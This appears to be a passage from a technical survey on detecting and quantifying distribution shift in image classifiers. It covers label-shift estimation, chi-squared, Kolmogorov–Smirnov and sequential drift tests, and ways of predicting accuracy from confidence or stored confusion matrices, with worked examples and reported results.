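With short windows, the likelihood method of Saerens and colleagues did slightly better in these experiments than any version of the confusion-matrix method. The researchers used it on a test set of 2,072 plant photographs with a classifier covering 10,000 species, and it raised accuracy from 38.0% to 41.4%. They advise against estimating the class mix at all when there are extremely few images.

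### Sharing information between similar classes

Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, treats both the matrix and the class mix as unknown and computes a probability distribution over their possible values. The starting assumption is that similar classes have similar shares. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, similarity comes from comparing the class names with a language-and-image model. The method then penalises a mix by

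(τ/2) Σ Wᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ)²

where the sum runs over pairs of linked classes, θᵢ is the logarithm of class i's share up to a constant, and Wᵢⱼ is the similarity. The data help determine the strength τ. A similar penalty applies within each column of the matrix, so rare classes can borrow information from their neighbours.

Kimura tested the method with 5,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled images. The error in the table is the sum of the absolute differences between estimated and true shares.

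| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Box Shift Estimation | 0.038 | 0.112 | 1.62 |
| RLLS | 0.016 | 0.072 | 0.92 |
| Likelihood, tuned on labelled data | 0.010 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| Kimura's method | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.22 |

These figures need some caution. Kimura reports 2.10 for the plain likelihood method on CIFAR-100, but that method only produces valid mixes, and two valid mixes can differ by at most 2 on this measure. The CIFAR-10 result also looks almost too good, because even an estimate from labelling all 10,000 images by hand would typically differ from the probabilities used to draw them by about 0.02. That leaves very little room for error from the classifier's mistakes.

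The starting assumption can also be wrong. "Cat" and "dog" are similar names, but a camera in a kennel records only dogs. Kimura proves that the bias from a wrong similarity graph shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total number of labelled and unlabelled images. The bias can be substantial when data is scarce, which is the situation the method is meant for. The penalty on the columns is also odd, because taken literally it pulls the rate at which cats are labelled "cat" towards the rate at which they are labelled "dog".

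### Attaching an interval

For two classes, the standard error gives an approximate interval. With more classes or few images, the approximation is less reliable, but two recent methods have guarantees that hold for any sample size.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) puts a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion, around every entry of C and every predicted share. It then solves the equations by Gaussian elimination, which subtracts multiples of one equation from the others until the last contains a single unknown, and works backwards from there. Every step computes a lower and an upper bound for each number. For example, elimination replaces an entry Cᵢⱼ with Cᵢⱼ − CᵢₖCₖⱼ/Cₖₖ. The new lower bound uses the lower bounds of Cᵢⱼ and Cₖₖ and the upper bounds of Cᵢₖ and Cₖⱼ.

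With ten classes, the algorithm starts from 110 intervals, all of which must hold at once. For 95% confidence overall, each interval may fail only about once in 2,200 cases, so each is about 1.8 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval. The elimination steps widen the result further. If the lower bound of a diagonal entry reaches zero, the algorithm returns no interval. This is most likely when the classifier is inaccurate, so it could easily happen with heavily degraded images.

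Li and colleagues keep the starting intervals but do without elimination. They accept every list of weights that some matrix and some predicted shares within those intervals could produce. Writing C⁻ and C⁺ for the matrices of lower and upper bounds, and q⁻ and q⁺ for the bounds on the predicted shares, the conditions are

C⁺w ≥ q⁻, C⁻w ≤ q⁺ and w ≥ 0

A standard optimisation method, linear programming, then finds the smallest and largest acceptable weight for each class.

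Their two-class example shows the difference. The entries of C lie in [0.3, 0.4] and [0.1, 0.2] in the top row, and in [0, 0.1] and [0.4, 0.6] in the bottom row. The predicted shares lie in [0.6, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.4]. For the weight of the second class, elimination gives a range of 1/9 to 1.2, and the constraints give 2/17 to 1. Elimination gives a wider range because it uses the upper bound of an entry in one place and the lower bound of the same entry in another, although an entry can have only one value in any given matrix.

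Li and colleagues prove that their intervals are never wider than those from elimination. In simulations with two classes, elimination's intervals were on average about 1.2 times as wide as theirs. With 200 or more classes, they were typically about 1,900 times as wide. With 500 classes, Li and colleagues' method took 1.7 seconds and elimination took 0.3 seconds.

Both papers check coverage using prediction sets, lists of labels meant to contain an image's true class with a stated probability. Si and colleagues' sets met their guarantee in every experiment, including one on CIFAR-10 with 27,000 labelled and 19,997 unlabelled images, but were needlessly large when the class mix had hardly changed. Li and colleagues simulated five classes of points instead of images, with a coverage target of 90%. Only the class mix changed in one version, while in the other the points of every class also became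 more spread out, a simple form of appearance shift.

| Sample size | Point estimate, new mix only | Intervals, new mix only | Point estimate, new mix and spread | Intervals, new mix and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.7% | 93.9% | 86.6% | 91.7% |
| 5,000 | 90.1% | 92.8% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| 100,000 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.7% |

With small samples, the intervals were wide enough to hide the effect of using the wrong matrix, but with more data they narrowed around an incorrect estimate. These intervals cover chance variation under the chosen matrix and do not account for the possibility that the system chose the wrong one.

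### How far apart the severity levels must be

The same reasoning shows how finely a system can measure severity. For a given candidate, each counted prediction of class i represents uᵢ images and each withheld prediction represents none. If the candidate is right, an image of any class represents one image on average. Its contribution to the total-count error then has a mean of zero and, for class j, a variance of

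sⱼ² = Σᵢ uᵢ²Aᵢⱼ − 1

The standard deviation of the whole error is √(Σⱼ xⱼsⱼ²).

In the earlier window of 700 cats and 300 dogs, the variance under the moderate matrix is 0.178 per cat and 0.335 per dog, so the standard deviation of the total is 15 images. The total predicted from the clean matrix is off by 149 images on average, so the system will almost never confuse the two matrices.

A mistake happens when chance moves the right candidate's error about halfway across the gap to its neighbour, because the neighbour's error is then closer to zero. To keep the risk from one neighbour below 5%, the gap must be at least 3.3 standard deviations. If g is the gap per image and s² the average variance per image, the window needs about

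T = (3.3 s/g)²

images. That is about 110 for clean against moderate.

Suppose the engineers divide each interval between the three stored levels into ten equal steps. The neighbours of the moderate matrix miss the total by only 17 and −22 images, and with 1,000 images the system picks the right level about half the time. It would seldom be off by more than one step, but it would need about 8,200 images to distinguish moderate from its milder neighbour with 95% reliability. In general, halving the step size quadruples the number of images needed.

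Based on the MNIST tables of Tragoudas and colleagues for a real network, it takes about 340 images to distinguish noise of variance 0.04 from clean images if they are all zeros, and about 84 if they are all nines. These estimates don't account for misread digits.

A longer window does not reduce the error from the stored matrix. The matrix's sampling error shifts the total with a standard deviation of √(Σⱼ xⱼ²sⱼ²/Nⱼ), where Nⱼ is the number of labelled images of class j. With 750 per class, this is about 12 images per 1,000, and the shift is in the same direction in every window. Levels 17 images per 1,000 apart are therefore too close together for such a matrix, and the engineers would need more labelled images or fewer levels.

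Longer windows reduce the error but also make the estimate less current, as Lipton and colleagues describe for label shift. At one image per second, collecting 8,200 images takes more than two hours, and fog can form and clear in that time. Taking pictures faster helps less than calculated, because the formulas assume independent images, and thirty consecutive video frames of the same truck provide little more information than one.

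## Raising an alarm on a continuing stream

A system that estimates a severity level and a class mix for every window still needs a rule for when to alert someone. Both estimates vary by chance from one window to the next, so users would soon ignore an alarm that went off at every difference. The usual solution is a statistical test, which raises the alarm only when the difference is larger than chance would normally produce.

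### Why predictions are enough to detect label shift

The system can detect a new class mix without solving any equations. Let p and p′ be the old and new true class shares, and q and q′ the predicted shares. Label shift leaves the confusion matrix A unchanged, so

q′ − q = A(p′ − p)

If A is invertible, the right side is zero only when p′ = p. The expected predicted shares therefore change exactly when the true shares do, so a test on predictions is enough to detect a change. The system needs to solve the equations only to find which classes became more common and by how much.

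The alarm alone doesn't reveal the cause, because fog can raise the number of "cat" predictions just as a real increase in cats would.

### The chi-squared test on predicted classes

The chi-squared test compares two rows of counts, one for a reference set and one for the window. Suppose the classifier labels 500 of 1,000 reference images "cat", and 550 of 1,000 new ones:

| Images | "Cat" | "Dog" |
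|---|---|---|
| Reference | 500 | 500 |
| New | 550 | 450 |
| Expected in each row if nothing changed | 525 | 475 |

The statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed counts O and expected counts E:

X² = Σ (O − E)²/E = 2 × 25²/525 + 2 × 25²/475 ≈ 5.0

With two classes, X² exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time when nothing has changed. This window's X² is above that limit, so it triggers the alarm. With ten classes, the limit is 16.9.

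The result depends heavily on the number of images. With 200 images in each row and the same percentages, X² is only 1.0. With 100,000 in each row, a difference of half a percentage point gives an X² of 5.0 and raises the alarm.

A simpler version of the test treats the reference shares as exact. In the example, the expected count for each label would then be 500, and X² would be 10. This version works well when the reference set is very large, but when the reference set is no larger than the window, treating the shares as exact roughly doubles the statistic and raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 17%.

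### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on probabilities

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the network's probabilities instead of its final answers. For each class, it takes the probability that the network gives to that class on every image, and compares the cumulative distribution functions F and G of the reference set and the window. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

Z = max |F(t) − G(t)|

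Tragoudas and colleagues look for the same kind of gap when setting their thresholds, but they compare severity levels and group images by predicted class.

Each of the ten classes has its own test, and each test could give a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% false-alarm rate equally among the tests, leaving 0.5% for each. With 1,000 images in each sample, this raises the gap needed for an alarm from about 6.1 to 7.7 percentage points.

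The Bonferroni correction is too strict when the tests overlap. With two classes, the probability of "dog" is one minus the probability of "cat", so the two tests are the same. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, measured a suitable limit instead. They ran the test 100 times on random splits of unshifted data and chose the p-value below which 5% of the runs fell. For datasets with two classes, this limit averaged 0.089, compared with 0.025 under Bonferroni. It is above the uncorrected 0.05, probably because their classifiers, random forests on tabular data, produce many tied probabilities, which make the test conservative.

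### An alarm for degradation alone

A third test uses the stored matrices and is not triggered by changes in the class mix alone. If the images are clean, the total-count error under the clean matrix averages zero for every mix. In the earlier example with 700 cats and 300 dogs, the standard deviation of this error is about 6 images, so an alarm set for errors above 10 images would go off for about 5% of clean windows. The moderately degraded window had an error of 149 images.

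Using this test alongside the chi-squared test helps separate the causes. A high X² with an error near zero suggests a new class mix, and a large error suggests degradation. The limit has to be somewhat wider than 10 to allow for sampling error in the stored matrix. The test misses any degradation that makes the network wrong without making it less confident.

### How well the tests detect shifts

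The best-known comparison is in *Failing Loudly* by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018). They trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and altered the test images in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating images and removing one class. Where applicable, they altered 10%, 50% or all of the images, and they repeated each experiment on five random splits. The table shows how often each of three tests detected a shift, averaged over all the alterations, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%.

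| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted classes (chi-squared) | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Class probabilities (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |

The test on probabilities did best overall, even though most of the alterations violated the label-shift assumption behind it. Its results varied widely between alterations:

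| Alteration | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 1 | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Noise, standard deviation 10 | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Noise, standard deviation 100 | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Some or all zeros (or another single class) removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Only one class left, some images also transformed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If brightness runs from 0 to 255, as is usual, the strongest noise has a variance of about 0.15 on the scale of Tragoudas and colleagues. The middle level has a variance of about 0.0015, which is far below the weakest level in their five-level tests. The low figures for removing a class are also less alarming than they look, because removing a tenth of the images in one of ten classes lowers its share only from 10% to 9.1%. Hardly any test could detect that change with 1,000 images.

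The tests also detected a shift that nobody had introduced. The official training and test sets of MNIST differ, mostly in the digit 6, which leans slightly to the right in the training set. The difference did not harm the classifier, but it would set off an alarm that used the training set as its reference.

In October 2026, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (*Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, 2026) reran three of the experiment's tests, which compare pixels or random combinations of pixels. The new detection rates differed from the originals by 3.0 to 5.3 percentage points on average, depending on the test, which supports the original measurements for those tests. They didn't rerun the tests on predicted classes or probabilities, so the result that matters most here still comes only from the original experiment.

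Their breakdown does show one advantage of using predictions. Adversarial images contain tiny pixel changes that are designed to make a classifier fail and have a large effect on the network's output. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images, two of the three pixel tests never detected these images and the third detected them in 7% of cases. In the original experiment, the test on probabilities detected them in 83% of cases across both datasets.

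Ayers, Ramanan and Khan (2025), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing*, applied the chi-squared test to the outputs of hidden units. They trained three kinds of network on MNIST to about 90% accuracy. For each hidden unit, they compared 30-bin histograms of its output on random sets of 500 images, and counted the unit as passing if more than half of the comparisons showed no significant difference. When they inverted the images, accuracy fell to between 5% and 11%, and at most 0.5% of units passed.

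However, only 60% to 77% of units passed on ordinary test images, although each comparison should have given a false alarm 1% of the time. A likely reason is that the researchers treated the reference histogram as exact when it also came from only 500 images. The pass rate still fell as added noise lowered accuracy, so it could work as a warning signal if engineers first measured its normal level.

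### When confidence stays the same

A monitor that tracks only confidence can miss a change in the class mix. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) showed this with language models that choose from a list of options, such as the topic of a news story. Each test stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 in which some topics had become much more common than others. The researchers tried several monitors that tracked confidence or the distance between new and familiar inputs, as well as a chi-squared test on the predicted labels of the last 50 items.

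The confidence and distance monitors detected at most 1% of the changes, because each story still looked ordinary and the models were as confident as before. Only the counts of predicted labels had changed. The test on those labels detected 95% of the changes with the smaller of two models and 99% with the larger, after about 36 items. When only half of the later items came from the changed mix, it still detected 80% and 86%. Its false-alarm rates on unchanged streams were 6% and 10%, above the 5% target.

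Image classifiers may behave a little differently, because their confidence can vary between classes. The MNIST network of Tragoudas and colleagues was slightly less confident about nines than about zeros, even on clean images. A stream that filled with nines would slightly lower the average confidence, but a count of predicted digits would reveal the change much sooner.

### Changes that barely move the predictions

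An invertible matrix guarantees that a new class mix changes the predictions, but the change can be tiny. Take the earlier classifier that recognises every truck but, in fog, gets only 55% of cats and 55% of dogs right. A reference window holds 250 cats, 250 dogs and 500 trucks. Two new mixes each replace 100 images of one class with 100 of another:

| True cats, dogs and trucks | Expected predictions | X² for the expected counts |
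|---|---|---|
| 350, 150, 500 | 260, 240, 500 | 0.4 |
| 350, 250, 400 | 305, 295, 400 | 20.3 |

The limit for three classes is 5.99. The test would almost certainly detect the loss of 100 trucks, but replacing 100 dogs with cats moves only ten predictions. The test would need about 24,000 images in each row to detect that change four times out of five.

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt prove that every nearly non-invertible matrix has such a blind spot. Let v be the eigenvector of A whose eigenvalue λ is closest to zero, so that Av = λv. If the class mix changes by a multiple c of v, the predicted shares change by only cλv. In the example, v adds cats and removes the same number of dogs, and λ is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1.

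They also worsened the classifiers for their 21 tabular datasets by replacing up to half of the predictions with random labels. The test on probabilities then detected fewer shifts. For hard predictions, if a fraction r of the labels is random, every change in the share of each predicted class shrinks by a factor of 1 − r. With half the labels random, the test needs about four times as many images to detect the same shift.

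Before deployment, engineers can use the stored matrix to find the weakest direction and list the changes that the alarm will probably miss. They should repeat this for every severity level, because a classifier that separates cats from dogs in clear weather may confuse them in fog. If it does, they could set the alarm on the combined count of cats and dogs and state that the system can't monitor the split between them.

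### Choosing the window and the reference

A long window detects smaller changes but takes longer to react to large ones. When only a fifth of the images in a window come from after the change, the difference in predicted shares is a fifth of its full size, and the expected X² is about a twenty-fifth of its full size. The best length therefore depends on which changes matter. In the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues, the test on probabilities detected 54% of large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect the same percentage of small ones.

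A sliding window gives equal weight to the last W images. The system adds each new prediction to the count and subtracts the one that leaves, so it has to store W predictions, and the count can jump when an unusual batch drops out. The alternative is exponential fading, in which each new image multiplies the old shares by a factor α just below one:

new share = α × old share + (1 − α) × latest prediction

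The latest prediction counts as 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. The running average needs no stored images and changes smoothly. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives its memory as about 1/(1 − α) images, which is about 1,000 images when α = 0.999. Because older images keep some influence, the random variation is as small as in a sliding window of about 2,000 images.

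The system also needs a reference to compare the window with. Pullu and colleagues used both a fixed reference, recorded before any change, and a moving one, taken from the images just before the window. A moving reference is good at locating a sudden change, but it soon fills with images taken after the change, and the alarm stops. If a lens clouds over slowly, neighbouring windows may never differ enough to raise an alarm. The stored matrices describe fixed conditions, so a fixed reference suits them better.

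### Why repeated tests need a stricter limit

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If the system runs an independent test every hour, it will raise at least one false alarm on 71% of days, and about 438 in a year. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5% with the Bonferroni correction would require a rate of only about 6 in a million for each test. The tests would then miss many real changes, and the guarantee would cover only that year.

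The windows are rarely independent either. Overlapping windows share images, and all windows are compared with one fixed reference set. If that set happened to contain too many easy images, every later window would look slightly degraded.

Saeed and colleagues simulated 200 unchanged streams and set their limits so that at most 5% of the streams raised an alarm. This accounts for overlapping windows, but it covers only streams of the simulated length. The higher false-alarm rates on fresh streams also show that the limits were a little too loose.

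### Sequential tests

A sequential test avoids these problems by updating a score after each image. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied each time by a factor that averages 1 if nothing has changed. The test raises the alarm when the score reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the stream runs.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, published in September 2026, uses this approach to monitor the entropy of the network's probabilities. It ranks each new image's entropy among those of n stored clean images, which leaves n + 1 possible positions. On an unchanged stream, the chance that image t lands in position j is

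(1 + number of earlier new images in position j) / (n + t)

The first new image is equally likely to land in any position among the stored entropies. With 50 clean images, if the first lands in position 12, the second is twice as likely to land there as in any other position, because the gap between the stored entropies on either side is probably wide. The formula accounts exactly for this repeated use of one reference set.

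The factor for each image is 1 + λZ, where Z is the image's rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus the expected rank. The method learns λ from earlier images, so it can bet on higher or lower entropy. If λ were already 1, eight images in a row with higher entropy than all 50 clean images would raise the score to about 22 and set off the alarm.

The table gives the number of new images the method needed to detect 80% of the shifts in CIFAR-10-C at level 5, along with the results of two earlier sequential tests.

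| Stored clean images | New method | Earlier test with a growing reference | Earlier test with a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | more than 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

The test with a growing reference adds every new image to its reference set, so corrupted images soon start to look normal. The other test keeps its reference set fixed but allows a large margin for that set's sampling error. The paper gives the results for corruption levels 1 to 4 only as plots, and the numbers for level 5 are a poor guide to mild corruption.

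More monitoring cannot fully make up for a small reference set of clean images. The paper proves a limit on detection for every test that controls false alarms without assumptions about the distribution. For example, if the monitored value is normally distributed and its mean shifts by half a standard deviation, no such test with 20 clean images can detect the shift more than about 72% of the time, even on an endless stream. With 50 clean images, the limit is about 97%.

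A long period without a shift also makes the test slower to detect one. In simulations with 1,000 reference values and a shift of two standard deviations, the test needed 11 observations to detect 80% of immediate changes, but 113 when the change came after about 4,000 normal observations. Engineers could restart the test every day to keep it fast, but each day would then have its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

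A test on entropy also can't distinguish degradation from a change in the class mix, but the same betting scheme could use the total-count error instead of entropy. Under the clean matrix of the cat-and-dog example, a withheld prediction adds 1 to the error, while a counted "cat" subtracts 0.031 and a counted "dog" subtracts 0.053. These amounts average to zero for clean cats and for clean dogs, so the 5% guarantee would hold even if the class mix kept changing. With λ = 5, the score would typically reach 20 after about 20 moderately degraded images. The guarantee would be exact only if the matrix were exact, and errors in a measured matrix could build up over a long stream.

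### Adding late labels

If some labels eventually arrive, the system can check the matrix directly. Many detectors use labels to monitor the overall error rate, but that rate also changes under label shift.

In November 2026, Prati and de Faria proposed monitoring each class separately, using recall and specificity when there are two classes and each class's full row of errors when there are more. These rates do not change under label shift. Their detector keeps a separate memory for each class because a rare class may be absent from a recent window. A class that makes up 1% of the stream is missing from 37% of windows of 100 images. On synthetic streams and four real datasets, the detector raised no excess false alarms under label shift, unlike detectors based on the error rate.

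Until a label arrives, their method uses the model's calibrated probabilities in its place. This recovered recall in some of the real datasets but only partly corrected precision and specificity. Calibration tends to worsen as a model degrades, so these provisional values are least reliable when the alarm matters most. If a system has stored confusion matrices, it is safer to use late labels to check whether each class's measured errors still match its column in the stored matrix.

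### Tracking the class mix continuously

Some users need a current estimate more than an alarm. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, extend the likelihood method, which adjusts each image's probabilities to the current guess of the class mix and averages them. They add a Dirichlet prior, which works like a set of imaginary images seen in advance. With N real images, the new share of class j is

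πⱼ = (αⱼ − 1 + sum of adjusted probabilities for class j) / (N + Σₖ(αₖ − 1))

Suppose α is 11 for both cats and dogs, which adds ten imaginary images of each. If the adjusted probabilities for 20 real images add up to 16 cats and 4 dogs, the estimate is 26/40, or 65% cats, instead of 80%. With 2,000 images in the same proportions, the estimate is 79.7%. The prior therefore makes the estimate more stable when there are few images but has little effect when there are many. The method also adjusts the α values to the data, so the prior need not favour equal shares.

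The full version goes through all the images in every round. The online version updates the estimate after each image, so the work per update depends only on the number of classes. Hu and Barria show that faster convergence makes the online estimate less precise, much as a shorter window does. They tested both versions on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, measuring error by KL divergence, which is zero when the estimated and true mixes match. The full version's error was up to 40% lower than that of the best earlier methods, and the online version's was up to 12% lower.

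An alarm based on the tracked class mix can use a limit that the user can interpret, such as a change of five percentage points in any class's share. Whether a change of that size harms accuracy has to be calculated separately. Because the tracker assumes label shift, fog can cause it to report a change in class mix that hasn't happened, so the system should check the severity level before using the tracked mix.

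## Turning the estimate into a predicted loss of accuracy

A noise variance of 0.08 means little to someone who wants to know how often the classifier is wrong. Once the system has chosen a severity level and solved for the class mix, one more sum answers that question. A random image from the window belongs to class j with probability πⱼ, the estimated share of that class. The classifier then gets it right with probability rⱼ(s), the recall of class j at severity level s. Adding up the classes gives

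accuracy = Σⱼ πⱼ rⱼ(s)

Suppose a classifier has recalls of 0.98 for cats and 0.97 for dogs on clean images, and 0.90 and 0.80 on degraded ones. For 700 cats and 300 dogs, the predicted accuracies are

clean: 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.97 = 97.7%

degraded: 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 87.0%

The recalls have to come from the full confusion matrix for level s, which counts every prediction. In the earlier foggy example with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the recalls give the true accuracy of 82.5%. The diagonal of the coefficient matrix gives 64.5% because it leaves out correct predictions below the threshold. Engineers therefore need to store both matrices for each level.

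The full matrix also gives the expected accuracy of each label. Among the 1,000 degraded images, we expect the classifier to label 630 cats and 60 dogs "cat", so 91% of its "cat" labels should be right. We expect it to label 240 dogs and 70 cats "dog", so only 77% of its "dog" labels should be right, compared with 95% on clean images.

Errors in the estimated class mix usually have little effect on the predicted accuracy. If the estimated share of cats is off by d, the predicted accuracy is off by d times the difference between the two recalls. On the degraded images, a five-point error in the mix shifts the predicted accuracy by half a point. In the earlier case where fog lowered both recalls to 0.55, the predicted accuracy is 0.55 for any split between cats and dogs, so uncertainty about the split hardly matters.

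Choosing the wrong level causes a much larger error. Mistaking the degraded images for clean ones would make the prediction 10.7 points too high. The recalls also have sampling errors. With 750 labelled images per class, the prediction of 87.0% has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

### Grading the mix and the degradation separately

If the mix reverses to 300 cats and 700 dogs while the images stay clean, the accuracy falls only to 97.3%. The table shows all four combinations:

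| Class mix | Clean | Degraded | Loss from degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 cats, 300 dogs | 97.7% | 87.0% | 10.7 points |
| 300 cats, 700 dogs | 97.3% | 83.0% | 14.3 points |

When both changes happen together, the accuracy falls by 14.7 points, and there are two ways to divide the loss. Changing the mix first gives 0.4 points for the mix and 14.3 for the degradation. Degrading the images first gives 10.7 for the degradation and 4.0 for the mix. The first division is more useful to an operator because 14.3 points is what a clean lens would win back today. With πⱼ for the old shares and π′ⱼ for the new ones, it is

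loss = Σⱼ (πⱼ − π′ⱼ) rⱼ(0) + Σⱼ π′ⱼ (rⱼ(0) − rⱼ(s))

where level 0 means clean images. The first sum is the loss from the new mix and the second is the loss from degradation.

A single grade can hide a fault, because the two parts can have opposite signs. Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network has a recall of 83.7% for cats and 97.1% for automobiles. If a stream goes from half cats to one-tenth cats, with automobiles making up the rest, its accuracy rises from 90.4% to 95.8%. If a dirty lens also lowered accuracy by five points, the overall figure would look almost unchanged, although the classifier had become worse at recognising the images. The two parts also need different responses. An operator can clean a lens, but a change in the mix may need no repair and may be what the user wanted to know about.

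### Setting the boundaries

The boundaries between grades should come from the loss of accuracy that the user can tolerate. Suppose the limit is five points, and the engineers have measured these recalls:

| Level | Recall, cats | Recall, dogs | Loss with 700 cats, 300 dogs | Loss with 300 cats, 700 dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
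| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10.7 | 14.3 |

Level 2 is acceptable for the first mix but not for the second, so a fixed rule such as "alert at level 3" would miss some harmful windows. The system should compute the loss for each window and grade the window by that loss. A user who wants a fixed level can base it on the class that loses the most accuracy, since no mix can lose more than that class does. Dogs lose seven points at level 2, so level 1 is the highest level that is safe for every mix.

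A cautious rule also accounts for sampling error. At level 2 and the first mix, the predicted accuracy is 93.5%, above the limit of 92.7%. But with 750 labelled images per class, a one-sided 95% lower bound on that prediction is 92.4%, which is below the limit, so the engineers would need more labelled images before they could declare this window safe.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another line of research predicts accuracy from the network's confidence, often without any degraded images. The simplest estimate is the average confidence, which is usually too high. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) proposed using only the change in average confidence. Their difference of confidences is the average confidence on familiar images minus the average on new ones, and the simplest version of their method subtracts this difference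 from the known accuracy. If the average confidence of Gogulapati's network fell from 98.1% to 93.1% on new images, its estimated accuracy would fall from 92.4% to 87.4%.

Twelve kinds of network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, were tested on new sets of images that included video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. The table gives the average error in the predicted accuracy, in percentage points.

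| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | 23 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 |
| Difference of confidences, subtracted directly | 7.2 |
| Difference of confidences, with a fitted line | 5.0 |

For the best version, the researchers used artificially corrupted images to fit a line that converts the difference in confidence into a difference in accuracy. This version therefore needs labelled, corrupted images, as the stored matrices do. It failed badly on ImageNet-A, with an error of 38.9 points. The makers of ImageNet-A selected its photos because a classifier got them wrong. This version also did worse than plain average confidence on two kinds of synthetic blur, and the researchers did not explain why.

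Average thresholded confidence, a method from 2022, learns a confidence threshold from labelled images. For Gogulapati's network, it would set the threshold so that exactly 92.4% of the held-out images exceed it. If 80% of new images exceed that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 80%. The candidate search also counts predictions above a threshold, but it uses the counts to pick a stored matrix.

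Using one threshold for all classes can give a wrong estimate when the mix of classes changes. Suppose a network classifies 90% of cats and 80% of dogs correctly, and the labelled images contain equal numbers of each, so its accuracy is 85%. If 80% of cats and 90% of dogs exceed the threshold, the estimated accuracy is also 85%. On a stream of only cats, however, the estimate would be 80% when the true accuracy is 90%.

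Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores*, therefore learned a separate correction for each predicted class. They trained one network on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the commonest class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, and tested it on 95 synthetic corruptions. They trained another to classify skin lesions and tested it on six collections from other institutions. These are the average errors, again in percentage points:

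| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | Skin lesions, other institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 31.3 | 20.1 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.8 | 15.3 |
| Difference of confidences, class-specific | 9.4 | 14.7 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| Average thresholded confidence, class-specific | 2.8 | 5.8 |

The thresholds did clearly better than the differences in both tests. The class-specific thresholds did better than the single threshold on CIFAR-10, but their gain on the skin lesions was too small to be statistically significant.

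### Estimating the whole confusion matrix

Accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare. If 1% of patients have a disease, a classifier that predicts no one has it is 99% accurate. Several recent methods therefore estimate all four cells of a two-class confusion matrix (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives).

*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of disease that the classifier gives each image. The sum of these probabilities over the positive predictions is the expected number of true positives, and the sum over the negative predictions is the expected number of missed cases. The method also gives a probability distribution for the count in each cell of the confusion matrix. For example, if two positive predictions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the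 expected number of true positives is 1.5, with a 54% chance that both are right, a 42% chance that only one is and a 4% chance that neither is.

Kivimäki and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true rates if the probabilities are perfectly calibrated on the new images. Nobody can check this condition without labels for those images. The method's confidence intervals account only for random variation, so when the calibration has drifted they can be narrow and still miss the true rates.

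*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) adapts the two older confidence methods to the same task. The threshold version uses labelled images to learn one confidence threshold for positive predictions and another for negative ones. The first is set so that the share of positive predictions above it equals the share that are correct, which is the precision. The second is set the same way for negative predictions.

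For example, suppose the classifier labels 300 of 1,000 new X-rays positive, and 80% of those predictions exceed the threshold for positives. That gives an estimated 240 true positives and 60 false positives. If 95% of the 700 negative predictions exceed the threshold for negatives, that gives 665 true negatives and 35 false negatives. The estimated recall is 240 / 275, or about 87%.

Flühmann and colleagues trained classifiers for three conditions (fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung) on each of three large chest X-ray collections. They tested every classifier on held-out images from its own collection and on the other two. The average error in the predicted accuracy was 0.7 points on the classifier's own collection and about 5 points on the others. Across all measures, the method with two thresholds did best. Adding up probabilities gave very poor estimates of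 precision, probably because the classifiers were miscalibrated. The researchers had left recalibration out of the main comparison after early trials showed no clear benefit, which made this a hard test of that method.

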